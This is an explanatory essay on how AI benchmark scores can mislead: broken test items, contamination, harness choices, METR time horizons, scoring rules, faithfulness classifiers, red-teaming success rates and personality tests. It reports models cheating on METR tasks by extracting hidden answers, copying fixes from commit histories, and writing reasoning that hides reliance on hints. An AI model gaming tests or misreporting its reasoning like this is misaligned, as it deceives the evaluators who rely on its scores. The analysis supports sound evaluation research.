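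OpenAI advised other developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, a similar set with longer tasks, and then audited that as well. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports the audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them. Software agents then examined the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken (27.4 per cent of the whole set). Five engineers also examined each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1 per cent). This time the reviewers did find lax tests, which were named as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the set by the engineers and 4.1 per cent in the agent review.

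The best models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent, or about 587 tasks. The agents judged only 531 tasks sound, so by their count a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken ones. The engineers' count raises that minimum to 105. Lax tests would explain some of those passes, but a model can pass a test that requires unstated details only by guessing or remembering them.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro. The company sells some of the models that these benchmarks compare, so it is not a neutral judge, but the problems are public and others can check them. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong by someone who audited the whole set, reports that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks are unsolvable as written. This is lower than OpenAI's figure but compatible with it, because OpenAI also counts tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

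Benchmarks written by experts can also have such faults. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known but uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and allowed for 10 per cent to be cautious. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12 in the June 2026 version, leaving 338. Epoch had therefore found errors in 147 of 350 problems, or 42 per cent.

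The 2 per cent counted only errors that somebody had noticed, and few people can check the answer to a problem that takes a specialist hours or days. The low estimate also affected what Epoch inferred about the models. Epoch estimated that they could solve less than 70 per cent of the problems, attributed another 10 per cent to errors, and concluded that the remaining 20 per cent or so were probably too hard. If about a third of the problems had fatal errors, those errors alone could account for the whole 30 per cent that the models seemed unable to solve.

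### Answers that the model has already seen

Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's items or answers in a model's training data, as with the leaked addition sums. Outsiders usually can't search a company's training data, so OpenAI tested whether models could reproduce the problems in SWE-bench Verified. It used GPT-5 to prompt its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had the solutions and could change its approach between turns. For the strongest cases, OpenAI used a judge model to check that GPT-5's prompts had not revealed too much. All three models reproduced the original fix, or the exact wording of a description, for at least some problems.

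A model that can recite a solution may still have solved the problem without using it. There is more direct evidence of recall in one problem, whose tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description did not call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it. Written reasoning is not always a true account of how a model reached its answer, but here it contains information that the model could hardly have found in the problem.

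OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. Those problems account for 31 / 500 = 6.2 points, slightly more than the record had risen in six months. Memorization may not explain all 31, since a model can sometimes guess a conventional name, and earlier models may have passed some of the same problems. OpenAI gave no estimate of how many points contamination adds overall. Still, faulty tests make contamination more damaging. When a test requires an unstated detail, a model that has memorized the original fix passes, while a model that is better at programming but never saw the fix fails.

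A model can also find answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro. It had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, which record past changes to the code.

Bean and colleagues point out that even without leaked answers, developers' methods come to suit a popular benchmark in particular over the years, because developers keep the techniques that raise scores on it. The ImageNet results suggest that this effect can be smaller than feared. Leaked answers look like the more serious problem for language models, because their training data include so much of the public internet.

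Designers can keep some items secret or generate new ones automatically. They can also add a canary string, a unique phrase that helps developers recognise the benchmark and keep it out of their training data. However, a model developer may still have access to secret items. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This isn't evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems, but outsiders can't easily check.

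### What do many benchmarks have in common?

If each benchmark has its own faults, one might hope to cancel them out by combining many benchmarks. Psychologists do something similar with latent factor models, which explain the correlations among many tests by a few abilities that nobody observes directly. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examines how well these models work for benchmark scores. The basic equation is

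*x* = L*f* + *e*

where *x* lists one model's scores on all the tests and *f* lists its unobserved abilities. The table of numbers L gives the strength with which each ability affects each test, called its loading. The last term, *e*, covers errors and whatever is peculiar to a single test.

The method can estimate loadings from correlations alone. Suppose that three tests depend on one ability, with loadings *a*, *b* and *c*, and that all variables have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If the observed correlations are *ab* = 0.72, *ac* = 0.63 and *bc* = 0.56, then

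*a*² = (*ab* × *ac*) / *bc* = (0.72 × 0.63) / 0.56 = 0.81

so *a* = 0.9, and the other loadings follow as *b* = 0.8 and *c* = 0.7. The ability accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in the first test, although nobody has measured it.

This kind of analysis tends to produce one dominant factor when applied to language models. Ilić and Gignac studied 591 models in 2024 and found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. A single factor, which they called "Artificial General Ability", accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variance. Burnell and colleagues studied 29 models in 2023 and found three factors, which they called language modelling, reasoning and comprehension.

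The names come from the researchers, because the calculation uses only correlations and anything that produces the same correlations will fit. Suppose, for instance, that all the tests in a set correlate 0.8 with the logarithm of the number of weights in a model, and have nothing else in common. Any two of them will correlate 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a factor analysis will report one common factor with loadings of 0.8. A researcher might call it general ability. If she compares only models of the same size, the correlation becomes

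(0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0

and the factor disappears. With several factors there is even more freedom. For any invertible matrix R, L*f* = (LR)(R⁻¹*f*), so many different sets of abilities fit the scores equally well unless the researcher adds restrictions. The "comprehension" factor of Burnell and colleagues affected tests of general knowledge, common sense and deduction, so other names would have suited it too.

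Kearns suspected that the dominant factor was largely a stand-in for size, and built size into the analysis. In his model, the abilities of language model *j* are

*f*ⱼ = *w* log *n*ⱼ + *u*ⱼ

where *n*ⱼ is its number of weights, *w* says how strongly each ability rises with size, and *u*ⱼ is the part that size does not explain. He also replaced the straight line between ability and score with an S-shaped curve that starts at the score for guessing, such as 50 per cent on a yes-or-no test.

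He fitted the model to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 groups of tasks, which range from parsing logical formulas to detecting sarcasm. The model did better than an ordinary factor model on measures of fit that penalise complexity, and the dominant factor no longer appeared. It also predicted scores on tasks outside the fitted data more accurately than a method based on principal components, which does not account for errors specific to one test.

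Model size explains only part of the variation in these factors. Ilić and Gignac found that size explained 25 per cent of the variation in the general factor. Burnell and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between the comprehension factor and the logarithm of size, so the two shared 49 per cent of their variance. Better training data and a real general ability might each account for part of the rest. Even where size does explain the factor, larger models may score higher because their size makes them more able, so an effect of size doesn't rule out a general ability. In Kearns's model, size affects scores through abilities in this way, but he acknowledges that the model can't establish causes.

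The leaderboard that supplied his data listed 4,576 language models with only 64 architectures, so many of the models are closely related. A factor found in that collection may reflect which models people chose to build and submit.

### When can we trust a ranking?

The ImageNet defence of benchmarks works if a fault affects all models alike. Suppose a share *q* of the items rejects every honest answer, and a model solves a share *t* of the others. Its score is (1 − *q*)*t*, so the model with the higher *t* always scores higher for any *q* below 1. FrontierMath seems to fit this pattern. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a news page that relays Epoch's posts, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

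Contamination can break the pattern because it may help one model more than another. If a model passes a share *m* of the faulty items from memory, its score is

(1 − *q*)*t* + *qm*

In SWE-bench Verified, *q* is at least 0.164. At that value, a hypothetical model that solves 92 per cent of the sound problems and has memorised nothing would score about 76.9 per cent. Another that solves 88 per cent of the sound problems and has memorised the answers to half the faulty ones would score about 81.8 per cent, almost 5 points higher, although it is worse at programming. That gap is about the size of the gains that developers were reporting.

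A ranking can also be unstable when the models have similar scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models that used survey data on families to predict how the lives of American teenagers would turn out. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the best model for school grades reached only 0.19. When researchers repeatedly resampled the test data, the top-ranked model for grades changed in more than half of the samples. Freiesleben and Zezulka still think the scores support the claim that such outcomes are hard to predict from the data usually available. On ImageNet, by contrast, only the ranking was informative.

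Even a stable ranking doesn't show which ability a benchmark measures. If benchmarks correlate 0.73 on average, a model that leads on one will tend to lead on the others, whatever abilities they are named after. A mathematics benchmark would pass Campbell and Fiske's check only if it correlated more strongly with other mathematics benchmarks than with history quizzes.

Many users also need more than a ranking. Imagine that a law firm wants to know whether a research tool will reduce errors in the advice it gives to clients. It has a benchmark on which the underlying model answers legal questions well, with the relevant text supplied. It also has a study in which lawyers caught most of the errors in memos that the complete tool had drafted. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that two well-supported inferences C₁ and C₂ need not add up to a well-supported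 chain:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

where Warr means "has enough support for its intended use" and C₂ ∘ C₁ means drawing C₁ and then C₂. In the law firm's case, the benchmark concerns a bare model and the study concerns a tool that searches for its own sources and has lawyers checking its work. Both involve "legal reasoning", but the conclusion of one is not the starting point of the other. Reynolds would have the firm compare the system, the cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period at each join, and supply separate evidence wherever they differ. The risk is real. Vendors of legal research tools advertised them as free of hallucinations because of how they had built them, and researchers later measured hallucinations on more than 17 per cent of queries.

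Reynolds adds that an average can erase differences that a later step needs, and this can affect rankings too. Suppose a legal benchmark has 50 questions on statutes and 50 on case law. Model A gets 45 and 35 right, and model B gets 35 and 43, so A leads by 80 to 78. A firm that asks almost entirely about case law should expect about 70 per cent correct answers from A and 86 per cent from B, so it would do better with B.

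## How much of a score comes from the test set-up and the scoring rule?

Researchers who test language models choose the test conditions, the scoring rule and the construct (the ability the test is meant to measure). Each choice can change a score a lot, even when every test item is sound. A school could likewise raise its pupils' mathematics marks without teaching them anything. It could change the conditions by letting them bring notes into the exam, the scoring rule by giving half marks for a wrong answer with a sensible method, or the construct by deciding that "knows algebra" means recognising an equation rather than solving one.

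### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so players have to experiment to learn what the controls do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number that human testers needed. In September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9 per cent with its Provider Adapter harness.

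Both set-ups use the same games, but they differ in how much the model keeps from one move to the next. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward the visible notes it writes and loses any plans it leaves out of them. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and it condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it. The foundation now publishes both scores and labels each one.

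The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much the model reasons before it acts, "max" for the 62.7 per cent and "high" for the 99.9 per cent. The full results allow a cleaner comparison.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
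| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Switching Astra from the Standard harness to the adapter raises its score by about 36 points at the highest reasoning effort and about 80 at "low". Changing the effort moves the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter. Because the two settings interact, nobody can split Astra's score into a fixed part due to the model and a fixed part due to the software around it. The adapter scores are also so close to 100 that they would hide any differences that harder games might reveal.

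Two months earlier, OpenAI had complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the benchmark's official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed old messages instead of dropping them, its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games, with about a sixth of the output. The foundation's own runs with Astra later showed a large effect in the same direction, so the evidence doesn't come only from OpenAI, which sells both the model and the interface it was recommending.

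There is a reasonable case for each harness. Human testers remember their own reasoning between moves, so the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people. It is also closer to what OpenAI's customers use. However, ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. A shared interface also makes it easier to compare companies, though it may put some at a disadvantage. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so removing that reasoning could lower their scores more than those of models trained differently.

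A comparison of two models should use the same harness for both. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology site TNW, describes how press coverage, including TNW's own, took one figure from each harness. The reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, a gap of 92.1 points, but Sol's figure came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which reduces the gap to 54.9 points. This is still a very large improvement, but 37 of the 92 points came from switching harnesses.

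### Does a cheated run count as a success?

The research organisation METR summarises a model's ability at software work by its 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by the time a human expert would need, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the time horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks a model can handle, not how long the model can run on its own. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

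To estimate it, METR has a model attempt each of its tasks several times and records every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits a curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* = *h*, the fraction is 1/2 whatever β is. For a model with *h* = 8 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts success on 80 per cent of attempts at 2-hour tasks and 20 per cent at 32-hour tasks.

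Results on individual tasks vary a lot around the curve. GPT-5, for instance, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On 90-minute to 3-hour tasks, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol but had trouble scoring attempts as pass or fail because the model often cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of harness. It calculated the time horizon in three ways.

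| Treatment of cheated runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The largest estimate is about 24 times the smallest, and they all come from the same runs.

Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, with three honest successes, three honest failures and four runs in which it cheats. Its success rate is 30 per cent (3/10) if cheating counts as failure, 50 per cent (3/6) if the cheated runs are discarded, and 70 per cent (7/10) if cheating counts as success. If the model had been unable to cheat, each of those four runs would have ended in an honest success or an honest failure, so its true success rate for the ten runs lies somewhere between 30 and 70 per cent. The 50 per cent figure is right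 only if the model would have done as well on the cheated runs as on the others, and it might have cheated on exactly the runs where it was stuck.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on what the score is meant to show. An employer who wants to know whether the model will do a job as instructed should count cheating as failure. Someone who wants to know what the model can do learns little from a cheated run, because the model may have been able to do the task properly. Counting the run as a success is hard to defend if the score is meant to measure programming ability, though the run does show that the model can find flaws in a test.

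METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. For several of the most informative long tasks, discarding the cheated runs left no data. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark results, which OpenAI supplied, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI also had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review covered confidential information and did not change its conclusions.

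Scores also depend on the rule for marking honest runs. METR's tasks have clear success criteria that software can check. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole rather than by automatic tests alone.

### What the fitted curve adds

Even without cheating, the horizon depends on decisions METR makes after the runs. On 3 March 2026, it corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The procedure had included a penalty on β², which pushed β towards zero and made each curve too flat (METR, 2026). A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its curve reaches 50 per cent near the long end of the range, where few tasks constrain it. A flatter curve reaches 50 per cent at a longer task length. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent and had less effect on earlier ones.

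The same post tests other reasonable analysis choices. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had the longest horizon at the time.

| Analysis of the same model | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Corrected standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Unpublished tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Unpublished tasks only, with the same adjustment | 5 h 20 min |

The adjustment matters because METR doesn't know exactly how long its tasks take people. It estimates that 80 per cent of individual human attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Because the data are this noisy, the tasks that seem longest are probably shorter than estimated. The size of the adjustment is very uncertain, since METR calculates it by adding more noise to the data and extrapolating backwards. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks. Most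 of the difference between the published and unpublished tasks comes from a handful of machine learning tasks at which the model is unusually good.

The post also describes an experiment in which METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures allowed the curve to be steeper. The measure is flawed because it can fall when performance improves, even if the flaw is small for most models.

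METR says that reasonable alternatives to its analysis generally give results within its confidence intervals, but these are wide, often a factor of two in each direction. It regards the choice of tasks as a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The current set has 228 tasks, 31 of which take eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only 5 of those 31 when it announced the set (METR, 2026). According to the tracker, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Two of the three values for GPT-5.6 Sol are above that limit, and the confidence interval of the third extends well past it.

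The horizon also applies only to the kind of work in the set, which is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note on the metric's limits, METR (2026) reports that horizons are fairly similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe public models' abilities at AI research as "getting harder to measure" in the full title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

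### Do abilities appear suddenly?

A scoring rule can change the shape of a trend as well as its level. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. They collected tasks, including multi-digit arithmetic, on which scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose steeply. This worried people who wanted to forecast what the next model could do, because the rise seemed impossible to predict from the smaller models' scores.

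Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. Suppose that an answer consists of ten tokens, that the model gets each one right with probability *p* independently of the others, and that it earns a point only if all ten are right. Its expected score is *p*¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
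|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

Going from 0.50 to 0.80 per token is a big improvement, but the score rises by only 11 points. Going from 0.80 to 0.95 is half as big and adds 49 points. On a test of 100 questions, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.50 would usually score exactly zero, so a graph would show no progress at all until the accuracy was quite high. (Real errors aren't independent, and if they tend to occur together, the effect is weaker.)

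Schaeffer and his co-authors found that more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives a point on a multiple-choice question only if the model rates the correct option highest. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement looked gradual.

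Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation in 2022 and thought it incomplete, and later work partly supports them. In 2024, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues compared models by their error in predicting text during training, not by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until that error fell below a certain point, even with continuous scoring rules. Schaeffer and other colleagues reported in the same year that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they also depend on how the model spreads probability over the wrong options. So the scoring rule explains many of the sudden jumps, but probably not all of them.

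Exact scoring is still right for someone who asks for a sum, because they need all the digits and a half-correct sum is useless to them. Partial credit is better for a forecaster who wants to see improvement before it becomes useful. The choice between them also affects how impressive a time horizon sounds. If a model had a fixed 0.90 chance of getting through each hour of a task without a fatal mistake, it would finish half of its attempts at tasks of ln 0.5 / ln 0.90 ≈ 6.6 hours. At 0.95 per hour, the figure would be about 13.5 hours. One could report the same change as a rise of 5 percentage points in hourly reliability or as a doubling of the horizon.

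### Three classifiers and 10,276 answers

Researchers can also use the same test conditions and award points the same way but still get different numbers, because they set different standards for what counts as having the property. One example is chain-of-thought faithfulness. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning is faithful if it describes what actually led to the answer.

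A common test is to add a hint to a question and check whether the model acknowledges using it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 models 498 questions with and without hints, each pointing to a particular wrong answer. The five types of hint included sycophancy hints, in which a professor favours the answer, and metadata hints, in which the answer appears in data attached to the question. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model changed its answer to the one in the hint, then used three classifiers to judge whether the written reasoning in each case acknowledged the hint.

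The simplest classifier searches the text for 38 patterns, such as "the professor suggested". It classified 74.4 per cent of the cases as faithful. The second uses the same patterns, but when none matches, it takes a majority vote of three language models. It classified 82.6 per cent as faithful. The third is a single judge model, Claude Sonnet 4, which applies a stricter test of whether the hint served as a reason for the answer. It classified 69.7 per cent as faithful.

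The choice of classifier also changes which models look most faithful. Qwen3.5-27B comes first of the 12 with the combined classifier, at 98.9 per cent, but seventh with the judge, at 68.3 per cent. OLMo-3.1-32B goes from ninth to third. The correlation between the two rankings is 0.67 (1 would mean the same order), but with only 12 models the confidence interval is wide, from 0.16 to 0.90.

The largest difference concerns sycophancy hints, where the combined classifier calls 97.3 per cent of cases faithful and the judge 53.9. These are the counts:

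| | Judge: faithful | Judge: unfaithful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined: faithful | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Combined: unfaithful | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The classifiers agree in (1,095 + 54) / 2,034 = 56.5 per cent of cases, but some of that agreement would occur even if they had nothing to do with each other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The expected agreement by chance is the probability that both say "faithful" plus the probability that both say "unfaithful":

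*p*ₑ = (1,978/2,034)(1,097/2,034) + (56/2,034)(937/2,034) ≈ 0.537

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Young calls a kappa of 0.06 "slight", following a conventional scale. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) notes that this scale was made for human raters in behavioural science and has no special authority for AI evaluation. Kappa itself is suitable here because the same two classifiers rated every case.

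Kappa is near zero largely because the judge applies a stricter standard than the other classifier, not because the two disagree at random. The judge labels 1,097 cases "faithful" and the other classifier labels 1,978. With those totals, they can agree on at most 1,097 "faithful" cases and 56 others, or 1,153 in all, which would give a kappa of only 0.064. The observed value is nearly that high. The other classifier also accepts all but 2 of the cases the judge labels "faithful", whereas about 30 exceptions would be expected by chance.

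### One property or two?

Young argues that his results are evidence against treating faithfulness as an objective, measurable property of a model. His explanation for the results is that the pattern search detects whether the reasoning mentions the hint, while the judge looks for signs that the answer depended on it. This explanation doesn't fit his argument very well. If mention and dependence are different properties, a model can have a definite rate of each, just as it can have one regurgitation rate for copied passages of 30 tokens and another for passages of 50.

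The sycophancy results fit the second reading. In a typical disputed case, the model's response mentions that the professor suggested B, then gives an analysis of the question and a statement that the analysis also leads to B. The response presents B as the product of independent analysis, although the same model had given a different answer without the hint. If faithfulness means reporting what led to the answer, the judge is right to call this unfaithful. A supervisor who only wants to know when a hint was present might find the mention sufficient.

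But two properties can't explain all the disagreement. For metadata hints, only the judge labels the answer "faithful" in 297 cases, and only the combined classifier does in 151. A stricter standard should not accept so many cases that a looser one rejects. In Young's example, a model refers vaguely to the "expected format" of the answer, which the judge counts as a reference to the metadata and the pattern search misses. For hints about how the answer would be graded, the classifiers disagree on 543 of 2,829 cases (19 per cent), 313 in one direction and 230 in the other. These disagreements mostly cancel in the average, so the overall rates are close, at 80.6 and 77.7 per cent. Young concludes that the choice of classifier barely matters for these hints, but it would still matter to a researcher who needs to know which answers are faithful.

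Testing whether dependence is a stable property would require at least two independent methods of measuring it, as Campbell and Fiske recommended for traits, but Young's study has only one. It also has no human labels to check the classifiers against, and the judge may be biased. The three language models in the combined classifier were given only the first 4,000 characters of the reasoning. The published figures for the pattern search are also inconsistent. Its rates for the five hint types, weighted by the number of cases, average about 82 per cent, but the overall rate is given as 74.4 per cent. This does not affect the kappa calculation, which uses the other two classifiers.

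A more basic limit is that all three classifiers only read text. They can detect whether a transcript attributes the answer to a hint or to the model's own analysis, but not whether that attribution is true. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) separates three requirements that such tests tend to mix. Sufficiency requires the reasoning to contain enough information to determine the answer. Completeness requires it to include everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Necessity requires the answer to change if someone alters the reasoning. A transcript can't establish necessity, because testing it means altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes.

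Such experiments have measurement problems too. Jia and colleagues compared two models that, according to four judge models, acknowledged hints in 89.4 and 54.3 per cent of cases. One measure of necessity, based on how sensitive the answer is to small changes in the reasoning, ranked the models in the same order. Another, based on how the answer probabilities shift when the model can't access its reasoning, ranked them in the opposite order. Jia and colleagues concluded that the second measure was unreliable. They may be right, but their standard of comparison was itself a judgement about whether the text acknowledged the hint, and with only two models, a useless measure would get the order right half the time by chance.

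On either reading, Young is right that researchers should use at least two classification methods, publish exactly what they are, and report the range of results. His paper begins with an example of what happens when they don't. An earlier study found that the model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39 per cent of the time, while Young's classifiers give 94.8 and 74.8 per cent. The studies used different prompts, model versions and classifiers, so nobody can tell from the numbers how much each difference contributed to the gap.

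### When can attack success rates be compared?

Similar problems affect red-teaming, in which testers try to make an AI system do something its developers want it to refuse. Many studies report an attack success rate, the share of the testers' goals that they achieved, and use it to say that one system is safer than another or that one attack method works better. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions that together are enough to make such a comparison meaningful.

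The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing. Nobody would compare two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Yet red-teaming studies do something similar when they allow different numbers of attempts. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* independent attempts is

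1 − (1 − *p*)ᴷ

For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 0.98, so a request that fails 99 times out of 100 will almost certainly succeed at least once in 392 attempts. One published comparison reported a rate of 0.89 for a new method and 0.31 for an older one, but the new method had 392 responses to choose from for each goal, and the older one had a single response. The difference might reflect a better method, more attempts, or both. Studies can report either kind of rate, but a fair comparison requires the same kind for both methods, as well as comparable goals, definitions of success and tester resources.

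The second condition is measurement validity, which means that each rate has to be a good estimate of the quantity in question. This fails if the test requests don't represent the behaviour that the developer prohibits. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that a well-known study had used to test for violations of a company's rules on political activity. They found that only one was a clear violation, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A system that answered all ten would look unsafe on this test, even though it had clearly broken the rules only once.

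It can also fail because of the judge, the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded. Let α be the true success rate, *s* the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and *f* the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected result is

reported rate = *s*α + *f*(1 − α)

Suppose two systems have the same true rate, α = 0.5. For system A, *s* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16, and for system B, *s* = 0.90 and *f* = 0.30. The judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. But the reported rate is 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 for A and 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 for B, so B looks less safe. This can happen even when the same judge scores both systems and its overall accuracy is equal on both.

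If researchers measure the judge's errors separately for each system, they can correct the rates by solving the equation for α:

α = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

This gives 0.30/0.60 = 0.5 for both systems. The calculation requires a sample of responses from each system that experts have labelled under an explicit definition of success. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies rarely report a judge's errors for each system, and that many don't define success clearly enough for anyone to calculate them. A comparison often can't be repaired afterwards unless the original testers kept detailed records of individual attempts.

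## Do tests built for people measure the same thing in a language model?

If a judge model makes different errors on two equally safe systems, one can look less safe than the other. A questionnaire can mislead in the same way when researchers move it from one population to another. Psychologists who compare countries or age groups therefore check for measurement invariance. A test has this property if respondents with the same level of a trait have the same chances of giving each answer, whichever population they belong to. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, take the formal definition from a 1993 paper by William Meredith:

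F(*x* | *w*, *g*) = F(*x* | *w*)

F(*x* | *w*, *g*) is the probability that a respondent from group *g* with trait level *w* answers *x* or lower. The equation has to hold for every answer, trait level and group. Here the groups are people and language models.

To see why comparisons fail without it, suppose that answers to "I am the life of the party", on a scale from 1 to 5, follow

answer = *a* + *bw* + *e*

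where *b* is the strength with which extraversion affects the answer, *a* is the expected answer when *w* = 0, and *e* is random error. Let *w* average 0 among people, with a standard deviation of 1. In this invented case, people have *a* = 3 and *b* = 0.6, and a chatbot whose developers trained it to sound cheerful has *a* = 3.8. If the chatbot's extraversion is exactly average, it will score about 3.8. Someone who interprets that score with the human values gets *w* = (3.8 − 3)/0.6 ≈ 1.33, which would make the chatbot more extraverted than about 91 per cent of people.

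In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) therefore asks researchers to show that both *a* and *b* match before comparing average scores. (For answers on a five-point scale, this check must account for the cut-off points between answers.) The equation also assumes that chatbots have some level of extraversion. Nobody can disprove this, but researchers can check whether the equations that describe people's answers also describe a model's.

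Comparisons between models can fail too. MMLU, a widely used benchmark, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Extra training on legal texts could raise a model's average substantially, and it would be odd to call that a gain in general intelligence.

### Agreeing with opposite statements

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on questionnaires about the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. These questionnaires include reversed items, such as "I am introverted", where agreement counts against extraversion. The scorer subtracts the 1-to-5 answer on a reversed item from 6, so a consistent respondent should get similar scores on ordinary and reversed items. A respondent who strongly agrees with everything gets 5 on ordinary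 items and 1 on reversed items, a difference of 4.

Among about a million people who took a 50-item test online, the average difference was close to zero. It was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for the other two models. GPT-4's difference is higher than 89 per cent of people's, which is suggestive but could be chance. The other two models' differences are far outside the usual human range.

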